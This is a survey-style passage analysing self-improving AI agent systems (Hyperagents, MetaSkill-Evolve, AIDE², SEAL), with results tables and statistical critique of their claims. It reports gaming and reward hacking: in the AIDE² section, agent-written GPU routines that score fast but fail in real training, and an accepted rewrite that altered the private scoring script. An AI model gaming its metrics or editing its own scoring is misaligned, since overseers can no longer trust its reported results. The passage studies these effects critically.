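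The search works much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, with the same kind of archive and almost the same rule for choosing parents. The difference is that the midpoint in the rule's weight formula, which was fixed at 0.5 there, is now the average score of the three best agents so far. So the search keeps favouring agents near the current best, however high or low the scores are. If neither agent has any children, one that scores 0.2 below that average has about a quarter of the weight of one that matches it.

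A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory and error handling, the code that reads the model's replies, and the number and order of its model calls. It cannot change the language models, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

In a side experiment, the researchers let the agents rewrite that last rule, starting from a random choice of parents. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with variants of a classic formula that adds a bonus for options the search has seldom tried. The average score over two tasks rose from 0.030 to 0.491, compared with 0.428 when parents stayed random and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the results give no reason to think the agents' rule was better than the handwritten one.

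### What the agents gained

In the main experiment, each hyperagent had two jobs. The first was to read an AI research paper and predict whether a leading conference had accepted it. Its score was the share of 100 unseen papers it predicted correctly. The second was to write a reward function, a formula that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot as it learns by trial and error. During the search, the agents wrote formulas for walking forward. The test required a new formula that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. Rewarding height directly makes the robot just stand tall, but a better formula makes it jump.

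The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 making the edits. Each run used about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for editing. The table gives median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original improver makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
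| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing handwritten solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

With only five runs, such an interval roughly spans the worst run to the best. If so, every run with an evolving improver beat every run with the original one, by a wide margin in paper review but narrowly in robot design (0.355 against 0.348). The frozen version works like Meta Agent Search, in which one unchanging program writes all the agents. It achieved almost nothing in paper review, whereas the frozen version of the Darwin Gödel Machine kept about three fifths of the gain on coding tasks.

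Hyperagents compares less favourably with the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, for which people rewrote the diagnosis prompt to cover the two new tasks. Hyperagents had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference is significant. The system therefore gained about as much from editing its own improver as the older system gained from skilled engineers' changes. This saves human work, but it does not show that an evolved improver is better than one people designed for the tasks.

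On the Polyglot coding exercises, the system raised its score from 0.140 to 0.340 on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark. The original Darwin Gödel Machine, which was designed for coding, had reached 0.380 and 0.307 on the same two measures. The researchers did not report a run on Polyglot with the improvement procedure held fixed.

### What the agents added to their improver

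Nobody told the meta agents to build any particular feature, but several runs produced similar ones. One was a tracker that records every generation's score in a file and compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five to show whether progress has stalled. Another was a function that adds a summary of earlier test results to the improver's own prompt. Some agents also wrote code that adapts the improver's instructions to the number of rounds left. The improver is told to make fundamental changes to the agent when more than five rounds remain, but only bug fixes and safe adjustments when one or two remain.

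The most elaborate addition was a persistent memory, a file of dated notes that later generations read before editing. According to one note, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced, with 61% correct. According to a later note, generation 66 fell to 52% because the previous edit had overcorrected, leading it to accept 94% of papers. The next edit gave the reviewer explicit grounds for rejection and told it to reject borderline papers.

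Other notes contain lessons about method. After a prompt telling the model to be a "rigorous and critical" reviewer proved unreliable, the generation 54 agent noted that it should "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". Its successors had the model list a paper's weaknesses and then apply fixed rules to decide whether to accept it. The agents also learned to check for lopsided answers. One reviewer accepted 99% of papers, and its accuracy was 49%. After an automatic check flagged the problem, accuracy rose to 63%.

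These are the habits of a competent engineer, and they plausibly make an improver better. But the evidence is qualitative, because the researchers did not remove the features one at a time to see which mattered. Some of the code is also cruder than its description. For example, the function that summarises recent results reads the last ten files in whatever order the computer lists them, which may not be the order the agents produced them in.

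An agent that is allowed to edit its improver won't necessarily do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), an independent test, ran Hyperagents on a task called Combat. Of the 80 changes that the system kept, 46.2% were to prompts or memory, 53.8% were to the rest of the scaffold and none was to the improver, so any gain in that run was first-order. The final agent still scored 1.433, compared with 0.751 for DeepSeek Harness, an existing scaffold. *SelfImprove-Bench* also applied the same mechanism to DeepSeek Harness and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. In that case, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the changes kept were to the improver.

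### Measuring the improver itself

None of the runs above is a same-start comparison. To compare improvers directly, the *Hyperagents* researchers define improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver M receives a starting task agent A and produces k new agents from A and its descendants. The measure is how far the best of them exceeds A:

imp@k = (highest score among the k new agents) − (score of A)

In the experiments, the program picks the best agent by its score on validation tasks and then reports its score on separate test tasks, so an agent cannot be picked for a lucky test score. M stays the same for all k rounds. As with the Self-Taught Optimizer's meta-utility, the result measures how well M improves task agents, not how well it improves improvers.

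*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes imp@k as a precedent for separating an agent's task scores from its ability to produce better successors. It also recommends reporting improvement against the number of tests, tokens and computing time. imp@k measures its budget in rounds, and an evolved improver may make more model calls per round than the original, up to a time limit. The comparisons below therefore use the same number of rounds but not necessarily the same amount of compute.

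The test task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which none of the earlier runs had included. The grader receives the problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of 100 solutions on which it agrees with human experts.

The researchers then took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robot design, choosing it by how much its descendants improved on it rather than by its own score. For each agent, they multiplied each descendant's gain by 0.6 for every generation between the two, then averaged the results. An agent whose child, grandchild and great-grandchild scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 above it would get (0.06 + 0.072 + 0.065)/3, or about 0.066. This method favours agents that lead to quick gains. It can also favour weak early agents, whose descendants have more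 room to improve, so the chosen agents were not necessarily the last or most refined ones.

Each transferred hyperagent had 50 rounds to produce a good grader, with its improver frozen. The transferred agents, like the original agent, scored 0.0 on grading at the start. After 50 rounds their best descendants had a median score of 0.630, an improvement (imp@50) of 0.630. The original hyperagent's imp@50 was 0.0. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine also had an imp@50 of 0.0 on the same test, so whatever they had gained on the earlier tasks did not help them improve a grader.

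Chen and colleagues had objected that this experiment moves the evolved task agent together with the evolved improver, so either could be responsible. In the November revision, the researchers met this objection by rebuilding each transferred agent from its chain of edits, leaving out all edits to the task agent in one version and all edits to the improver in another. The table lists the five runs of each version in the order of the source runs.

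| What moved to the new task | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original hyperagent) | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

In the first and third rows, the improver works on the original task agent for 50 rounds, and only the improver differs. The evolved improver's worst run reached 0.55, and the original's best reached 0.13. If the two were equally good, all five of the evolved improver's runs would beat all five of the original's only once in 252 times. The task agent alone helped a lot in one run and little in the others, so the head start that Chen and colleagues worried about is possible but does not explain the main result.

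Among the experiments described so far, this one gives the strongest evidence that an agent's own edits made its improver better. But it covers only one new task, and it compares the evolved improvers only with the very simple one they started from.

### Did the improver only learn to fix the output format?

The original agent scored 0.0 on both paper review and grading because its answers were not in the format the scoring program required. The researchers call this "an interface failure" and acknowledge that part of the early improvement in paper review came from learning the interface. Even a model that understood the papers would score zero if it replied with a paragraph when the program expected the word "accept".

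A program that always gave the same correctly formatted answer could earn a large part of each final score. The reviewer that accepted 99% of papers was right about 49% of the time, so a program that always printed "accept" would raise the score from 0 to about 0.5. Only the remaining 0.2 or so of the median 0.710 requires judgement about papers. In grading, the best evolved grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If so, a program that always awarded 7 points would score around 0.35, a little over half of what the evolved improvers achieved. ProofAutoGrader, a handwritten prompt run once per solution, scored 0.670, more than the transferred agents' median.

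A score of zero also severely limits the search. The program tests an agent on the remaining tasks only if it gets at least one of its first ten right, and if every agent scores zero, the rule for choosing parents can use only their number of children. An improver that fixes the format early then gets dozens of rounds of informative feedback, while one that never fixes it keeps guessing. A modest difference in skill could therefore produce a gap between 0.0 and 0.6.

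The same fault weakens the comparison on the robot task, where format was not the main problem. The agents in those runs did both tasks, and an agent that failed the first stage of either did not go on to the second stage of the other. An agent whose paper reviews were still in the wrong format could therefore make only three of its six attempts at the robot task, and the program scored the other three as zeros. Part of the frozen improver's poor result on the robot task may come from its failure on paper reviews.

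The second-order gain is still real. The original improver had 50 rounds to get a grader to return a valid mark, and in three runs out of five its best agent scored no better than the starting one. The evolved improvers succeeded in every run, on a task they had not seen before. But the cause could be a single change. The original prompt did not mention the earlier test results, and an improver that reads them would soon notice that no answer had registered. If so, a gain of this size could not recur, because there is only one such omission to fix.

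Several results in the appendices help show how much more the agents learned. In one of the transfer runs on grading, generation 3 listed the possible marks with definitions, which stopped the model from solving the problems instead of grading them. That edit helped the model understand the task, while later edits improved the grading itself. Generations 18 and 37 added decision procedures and examples of borderline cases, and generation 168 added a checklist for each item and a decision tree for choosing the mark. In robot design, generation 8 listed the variables the model was allowed to use in the simulator, and the model stopped writing formulas that crashed.

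The cleanest evidence comes from a 200-round run that combined an evolved improver with a working grader, ProofAutoGrader, as its task agent. The score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the 100 test solutions, a difference of three solutions, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that guided the search. The new grader correctly identified 43 solutions as almost correct, compared with 13 for ProofAutoGrader, and 72 as partly correct, compared with 47, but the share of fully correct solutions it recognised was 6 percentage points lower.

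With no format fault to fix, the gain is about 4 points instead of 60. It is also only a first-order gain, because the researchers did not run the original improver from the same grader. Starting both improvers from ProofAutoGrader, or from the original agent with its output format repaired, would settle the question, because any remaining difference would reflect skill at improving a grader. The researchers estimate that a round uses roughly 0.33 million tokens for editing and 0.11 million for testing on 100 solutions. Five runs of 50 rounds with each improver would therefore use about 220 million tokens, less than the total for three of the main runs.

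### Two hundred rounds

Meta's researchers also tested whether earlier self-improvements still help later on. They ran the transferred hyperagents on grading for 200 rounds, this time letting them keep editing their improvers, and compared them with the original hyperagent under the same conditions. The transferred agents reached a median of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720) and the original reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680), which is not a significant difference.

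The head start had thus nearly disappeared. An original hyperagent that could edit itself caught up with agents that had evolved for 100 rounds elsewhere, which suggests that useful changes to the improver are fairly easy to find. The transferred agents had reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with their improvers frozen. Another 150 rounds, with the improver free to change, brought them only to 0.640. These are medians from separate sets of five runs, so the exact difference means little, but they show no clear acceleration.

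The researchers note that gaining a few points is harder at a score of 0.6 than at 0.1, which could hide continued progress in the improver. In their experiments, improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason. Grading scores still had some room to rise, since the run that began with ProofAutoGrader reached 0.700.

A final score after 200 rounds is an indirect test of compounding. For a direct test, researchers could take the improvers from, say, rounds 25, 50 and 100 of one run, give each a copy of the same task agent, and compare their imp@50. The published experiments compare only the original improver with one evolved improver per run. The claim in the paper's abstract that the improvements "accumulate across runs" fits the data less well than the statement in its introduction that the results "do not yet establish unbounded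 or self-accelerating improvement".

### Evolving a written policy for improvement

An improver can consist of text instructions instead of program code. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), five model-driven agents work in turn to revise a skill, which is a text file of instructions that an agent consults while it works. One diagnoses a failure, one looks up similar cases, one decides how many new versions to try, one proposes an edit and one carries it out. Each follows its own instruction file, and together these files make up the meta-skill, the system's policy for improvement.

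The task skill changes in every iteration and the meta-skill in every second one. To revise the meta-skill, the program writes up the recent edits and their results as if they were a failed task, and the same five agents then rewrite their own five files. Each line of descent keeps its own meta-skill. When the program chooses which version to develop next, it adds up three terms:

priority = U + 0.5 × P + 0.25 × N

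U is the version's score on validation tasks, P is the average amount by which its children have improved on it, and N falls as the program selects the version more often. P is meant to reward a good improvement policy, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses descendants' results to choose parents. A new version of the task skill must beat its parent before it can become a parent itself, but in the published procedure a new meta-skill takes effect immediately, without such a test.

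All the agents ran on Google's open model Gemma-4 31B. Wang and colleagues tested the finished skills on unseen tasks from three benchmarks. OfficeQA has questions about U.S. Treasury Bulletins, a government financial publication; SealQA has questions that need a web search; and ALFWorld has household chores in a simulated text environment.

| System | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
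| No skill | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Handwritten skill | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
| Evolving skill, frozen meta-skill | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Evolving skill and meta-skill | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

With the meta-skill frozen, the system made about three quarters of its total gain on OfficeQA and half on SealQA. Evolving the meta-skill added 6.38 points on OfficeQA, 8.05 on SealQA and 1.92 on ALFWorld. Every ALFWorld score in the main results corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 52, so the ALFWorld gain may come from one more completed task.

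Wang and colleagues credit the extra points to the evolving meta-skill, which they describe as the only difference between the last two rows, but they list two others in their set-up. The frozen version tried one new skill per iteration, where the full system could try up to three, and it could not borrow ideas from other lines of descent. More attempts and more ideas could raise the score even if the policy never improved. The evolved policies also had little time to take effect. The standard run has five iterations and revises the meta-skill after the second and fourth, so a revised policy could guide the last three at most.

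The differences are also small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and on a test of about 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 5 points by chance. Some of their other results are hard to explain without a lot of noise. For example, when neither version borrowed between lines of descent, the full system scored 39.84% on OfficeQA, 9 points less than the frozen version.

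Longer runs scored lower when the system still revised its meta-skill only three times. With six iterations, it scored 48.94% on OfficeQA, the same as with a frozen meta-skill. The score fell to 41.35% with 12 iterations and 39.84% with 24. Wang and colleagues conclude that a meta-skill goes stale if the system revises it too rarely, and that its rewrites then undo useful changes to the task skill. But the program keeps the skill that scores best on the validation tasks, so a longer run should score lower on the test only by chance or by overfitting to those tasks.

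## Does a self-improved research agent run the loop better than the agent that built it?

The transfer experiment in Hyperagents compared the evolved improvers with an original whose whole prompt was a single instruction. Researchers at Weco AI ran a harder comparison in September 2026. In their system, AIDE², a research agent that people developed over two years rewrites a simpler research agent. The researchers then put one of the rewritten agents in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-engineered agent in the same role. The two did about equally well, but there were too few runs to show which is better.

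### How one research agent rewrites another

A research agent here receives a working program and a way to score it, such as code that trains a model and the accuracy of that model. It then spends a fixed budget looking for a version that scores higher. AIDE² nests two such agents. The inner agent works on three kinds of task: machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimisation problems that programmers approach with rules of thumb, and harness engineering, which means improving another agent's prompts, memory and feedback. The outer agent tries to improve the inner agent's source code.

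At each step the outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best version so far. The new version then attempts every task several times, under a dollar limit that covers its model calls and the cost of running its solutions. While it works it sees only a public score. When the money runs out it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks, and the loop keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Grading on private data changed which rewrites the loop kept, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the best version so far on the public score.

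The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a simplified relative of Weco AI's AIDE ML, an open-source program that drafts, debugs and tests code. It grows a tree of candidate solutions and always builds on the one with the highest score. The outer agent is Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents run on Gemini 3 Flash, which matched or slightly beat more expensive models on these tasks at the same budgets.

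Weco builds such agents commercially, and its founders, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, are among the paper's five researchers. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang presents a platform that customers use for work from fraud detection to speeding up code for graphics chips. Weco gains if the loop works, although the agent the loop had to beat was its own product.

### The eight-day run

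The main run lasted eight days and covered 100 agents, the original and 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The waits between acceptances were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, and there were no acceptances in the last 14 steps of the run. A loop that was getting better at improving agents might be expected to find improvements faster, but the waits didn't steadily shorten. The loop may still have been getting better, since later improvements are presumably harder to find.

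*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates that if all 99 rewrites were worthless, about 4.2 would still be accepted by chance on average. The standard deviation of that count is about 1.9, so seven acceptances is somewhat high for chance, while two and four are consistent with it. Some proposals crashed and received no grade, which lowers the expected number slightly. The gains were also small, averaging about 0.011 per acceptance, and the Weco researchers describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small relative to the variation between runs. However, luck could explain the whole rise of 0.075 only if a single grade had a standard deviation of about 0.03. The loop used these grades to choose which rewrites to keep, so evidence of real progress has to come from tasks outside the loop.

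### Results on four held-out benchmarks

The researchers tested the starting agent, the best agents after 47 and 85 steps (AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅) and the human-engineered agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. ALE-Bench contains long optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains data-science competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks built on machine-learning research code. For WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather forecasting program, a type of problem not among the selection tasks. The table gives each score with one standard error.

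| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | FML-Bench (% improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

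Both rewritten agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the loop produced better research agents. Most of that gain came by step 47. The last two accepted changes clearly improved results only on ALE-Bench.

The comparison with the human-engineered agent is less one-sided than the run's grades suggest. AIDE₈₅ has a large lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent did no better there than the starting agent, so it was a weak baseline. The lead on WeatherBench 2 comes from three runs of a single task, in which both rewritten agents found the same family of changes every time and the human-engineered agent did so at most once. On MLE-Bench the lead is about one standard error. AIDE₈₅ and the human-engineered agent are level on FML-Bench, where Weco has shown its production agent to be strong, ahead of six others in a comparison that leaves out the agent built by the benchmark's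 creators.

The type of budget may explain part of this pattern. On the other three benchmarks, the main limit was a budget of $5 or $15 per run, so an agent that spent less on each step could take more steps. On FML-Bench, every agent had 100 steps regardless of cost.

The rewrites also helped with models that the loop had not used. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ scored 1858 on Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1796 on Fable 5, a far more expensive model. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and with Fable 5 they were within the margin of error.

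A side result concerns reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote fast routines for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the routines were still fast inside a real training program. The starting agent's routines failed the check in 55% of 38 cases, AIDE₈₅'s in 32% and the human-engineered agent's in 39%. The last two figures are three cases apart. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software firm's summary of Weco's first announcement in July, gives 63%, 34% and 42%. Both accounts rank the three agents in the same order, but their figures for the starting agent differ by 8 points, about as much as the gap between AIDE₈₅ and the human-engineered agent in either.

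### What the rewrites changed

The main change in AIDE₈₅ is its search policy. It drafts solutions under five fixed strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and later solutions inherit the strategy of the draft they descend from. It mostly chooses the next strategy with UCB1, a formula from 2002 that favours options with good results and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. In 30% of steps it instead picks a strategy at random, weighted towards those whose best solution scores higher. Every fifth step it takes the best solution so far and develops it under a different strategy. The starting agent could spend nearly its whole budget refining the descendants of one early draft.

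The second change is to the context, the text sent to the language model with each request. AIDE₀ includes every earlier solution and its output, so its prompts keep growing, and some runs ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's limit. AIDE₈₅ sends a short summary of the original program and recent attempts. If at least 15% of the attempts have crashed, it adds up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were about one-seventh as long as AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about one-fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

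These are good engineering decisions, and most have precedents. The rejected proposals drew on similar known methods, such as separate populations that exchange solutions, tournaments judged by a language model, restarts, and majority votes. GPT-4 had drawn on the same kind of knowledge when it rewrote the Self-Taught Optimizer. The loop's contribution was to find out which methods work for this agent at this budget. Majority votes, for example, never survived, and the outer agent repeatedly explained in its notes that extra model calls use up money that could pay for more search.

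Not all of the accepted code is useful. AIDE₈₅ contains a rule meant to stop it from submitting a solution that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule over the held-out runs, it never changed the agent's choice. They say it is unclear which components drive the results and which are leftovers.

One accepted change altered how the agent was scored. The private scoring script for one task failed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. The researchers point out that the loop could have exploited the fault but repaired it instead. Still, the patch can raise the grade without making the agent better at research, and the private scoring is not fully independent of an agent whose code can alter it. The held-out benchmarks do not have this problem.

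### Who did the editing

During those eight days the outer agent never changed. The paper writes each step as

a_k = a_out(a_<k, g(a_<k))

where a_k is the agent proposed at step k, a_<k stands for all the earlier ones and g for their grades. The outer agent, a_out, carries no step number because it is the human-engineered agent at step 1 and at step 99. The seven improved agents were objects of the editing and did none of it themselves.

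*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* opens by describing AIDE² as a system that "proposes changes to its own code". That is true in the sense that both loops use tree-search agents from the same family. But in the terms used for the bug-fixing agent, S changed seven times while M stayed the same, as in Meta Agent Search. The paper uses "second-order generalization" to mean that improvements carry over to benchmarks outside the selection tasks. This differs from a second-order gain, because improvements in the task agent can carry over even if the improver does not change.

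The task agent in Meta Agent Search answers science questions, so it has no obvious use as a designer of agents. The inner agent in AIDE² has become good at improving code against a score and has practised on other agents' harnesses, which is a small version of the outer agent's job. Its improvement is still a first-order gain, but on tasks that closely resemble improving an agent. That gain is therefore more likely to carry over to the outer agent's job than better bug fixing is to carry over to self-improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

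The two jobs still differ in ways that matter for these rewrites. An inner agent makes many attempts that each take little compute, and much of what AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ gained comes from reducing the compute per attempt. In the outer loop, testing a proposal takes far more compute than generating it, so shorter prompts save little. An outer agent also gets few results, and they are noisy. It may do better to study each result closely than to work from a summary, as the designer in *Meta-Harness* did when it had the full logs.

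### The ignition test

The researchers ran what they call the ignition test to find out whether the skill carries over. They reason that gains can accelerate only if a discovered agent runs the loop better than the agent that discovered it, and that an improved agent should move to the outer loop only after passing such a test.

The test compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-engineered agent as the outer agent, which rewrites the code of an inner agent. Both started with AIDE₄₇ as the inner agent, so AIDE₄₇ began by rewriting a copy of itself. The human-engineered agent was also the outer agent in the main run. Each outer agent had three independent runs of 50 steps, graded the same way.

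The average final grade was 0.780 when AIDE₄₇ ran the loop and 0.782 when the human-engineered agent did. AIDE₄₇'s average reached its final range after roughly 20 steps, and the human-engineered agent's after roughly 40. Final grades varied enough from run to run that the researchers claim no advantage for either agent, and they do not treat AIDE₄₇'s faster rise as established. They do report that AIDE₄₇ showed no obvious loss of ability in the outer role.

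Noqta reports that Weco ranks self-improving systems on a ladder. Weco claims to have reached the first level, "Net Positive", with a sustained improvement that generalises and beats a fair human baseline at a fixed budget. It does not claim to have reached the second level, "Ignition", which requires the improved agent to be the better improver. Noqta quotes the company as saying, "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system."

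The rewriting may have made AIDE₄₇ better at improving agents even though it only matched the agent that built it. The test compares those two agents, which answers the question about ignition, but it doesn't try AIDE₀, the agent AIDE₄₇ descends from, as the outer agent. Two explanations therefore remain possible. If AIDE₀ would have been a poor outer agent, then 47 steps of rewriting turned a poor improver into one that roughly matches two years of human engineering. If AIDE₀ would have done just as well, the rewriting made no difference to the ability to improve, and perhaps any competent search agent running on Opus 4.7 gets the same results.

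### What a decisive version would need

Three runs on each side are too few for almost any outcome to be convincing. Even if the two outer agents were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other one time in ten by chance, and that is the most lopsided result possible. The number of runs needed for a better test depends on the noise. If final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the better agent added 0.005, each side would need about 32 runs for the difference to equal twice its standard error. At the speed of the main run, those 64 runs of 50 steps each would take 256 days one after another, and running them in parallel would be very expensive. The researchers call a definitive comparison prohibitively costly.

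The comparison is noisy because an inner agent's search takes a different course each time, the scoring of its solution may vary, and a lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for everything that follows. Each run's final grade is also the best of up to 51 noisy grades, so luck inflates the grades on both sides and blurs the difference between them. Retesting each run's final agent on the held-out benchmarks would remove this bias, and the researchers say stronger conclusions would require it.

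The choice of starting agent may also have hidden a difference. When the human-engineered agent runs the loop, the test nearly repeats the second half of the main run, which also started with AIDE₄₇ as its inner agent and ended at 0.778. That run and both averages in the ignition test finished within 0.004 of one another, so Gemini 3 Flash may be unable to score much above 0.78 on these tasks at these budgets, whoever writes its scaffold. If so, final scores can't distinguish a good improver from a very good one, and the speed of improvement is more informative. Starting from AIDE₀ would leave more room to improve. It would also remove a possible advantage for AIDE₄₇, since the human-engineered agent had already used its most obvious ideas to produce the code that both sides began with.

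A shorter test could therefore start from AIDE₀, stop after 20 steps and compare AIDE₀, AIDE₄₇ and the human-engineered agent as outer agents. Each run would use about 40% of the resources of a run in the ignition test, so the same budget would cover 15 runs, five with each agent. That is still few, but a much better improver should have a visible advantage within 20 steps from a weak start. The researchers would need to fix the measure in advance, for example the grade after 20 steps on freshly repeated trials, because the observation about 20 versus 40 steps came from looking at the finished curves.

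Even a clear win for AIDE₄₇ would show only one second-order gain, because the ignition test keeps the same outer agent for all 50 steps, however good its successors become. To test for further gains, the researchers would have to make the winner the outer agent, let it produce a new agent, and repeat the comparison, this time comparing the winner with the new agent.

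## Do models that train themselves get better at training themselves?

The systems described so far, from the Self-Taught Optimizer to AIDE², rewrote their scaffolds but did not change their language models' weights. Because a language model makes the proposals in all of them, changing its weights could matter more than any edit to a prompt or tool. A more capable model might be better at finding faults, writing fixes and judging results. According to Ren and colleagues, gains made in the weights are also more stable and carry over to varied tasks.

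Experiments that update model weights have shown one clear gain in a model's ability to improve itself: it can learn to write better training data for itself. But people designed the procedure that teaches it to do this, and that procedure does not improve. Agents can also train other models, with mixed success, but the main tests of this skill never have the trained model do the next round of training.

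### A model that writes its own training data

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, which people or a stronger model usually prepare. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave this job to the model itself. In their system, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples and sometimes the settings for training on them. SEAL teaches the model to write useful self-edits in four steps:

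1. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits.
2. The program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score determines the self-edit's reward.
4. The program fine-tunes the model on the self-edits that earned the best rewards, so that it writes more like them.

The first three steps form an inner loop, and the fourth is an outer loop of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The copies from step 2 are used only to measure the rewards. In the notation used earlier, the reward is u(M(S)), the system's score after the improver has worked on it, but here the improver and the system are the same network. SEAL rewards self-modification directly, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for fixing bugs and relies on that skill carrying over to self-modification.

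In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, had to absorb facts from passages in a reading-comprehension dataset. Its self-edits were lists of each passage's implications. The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages, and each round required 750 small fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two graphics chips. The researchers then tested the model on 200 new passages with a total of 974 questions.

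| Data used for fine-tuning | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before outer-loop training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's implications, after outer-loop training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

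Outer-loop training increased the benefit of the model's self-written data by 7.3 points on single passages it had never seen. This gain is second-order, and the comparison is close to same-start. The two versions begin from slightly different weights because, in SEAL's algorithm, the model that writes the self-edit also receives it. A cleaner test would have both versions write data for copies of the original model, and Zweiger and colleagues note that the writer and the recipient could be separate models. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is too small to distinguish from chance.

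The model partly learned to write more. In the paper's example, its self-edits grew more detailed over the rounds. Prompting for longer self-edits also raised scores without any outer-loop training, though the training then added a similar margin.

A smaller experiment used ARC puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. Each self-edit was a set of choices from a menu, such as whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples, and how fast and for how long to train. The model's choices led to a correct answer in 8 of 40 attempts (20%) before outer-loop training and 29 of 40 (72.5%) afterwards. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. A single recipe tuned by people solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that a good recipe could solve.

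SEAL therefore makes the model better at editing itself, but the reward, learning method and questions that teach this skill stay as people designed them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or rewrites the scaffold. SEAL limits it to data and settings for a fixed update method, within a template that the model cannot change. A model that writes better self-edits does supply better candidates to the next round of the outer loop, which is a weak form of feedback. But SEAL overtook GPT-4.1 within two rounds, and later rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model quickly settled on a style of breaking passages into easily learned facts.

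### What successive edits erase

Gains can build up in the weights only if each update leaves earlier ones intact. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by giving a model eight passages in sequence. The model wrote a self-edit for each passage, trained on it, and then answered questions about all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated, but never collapsed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it occurs because new training changes the same weights that hold the old knowledge.

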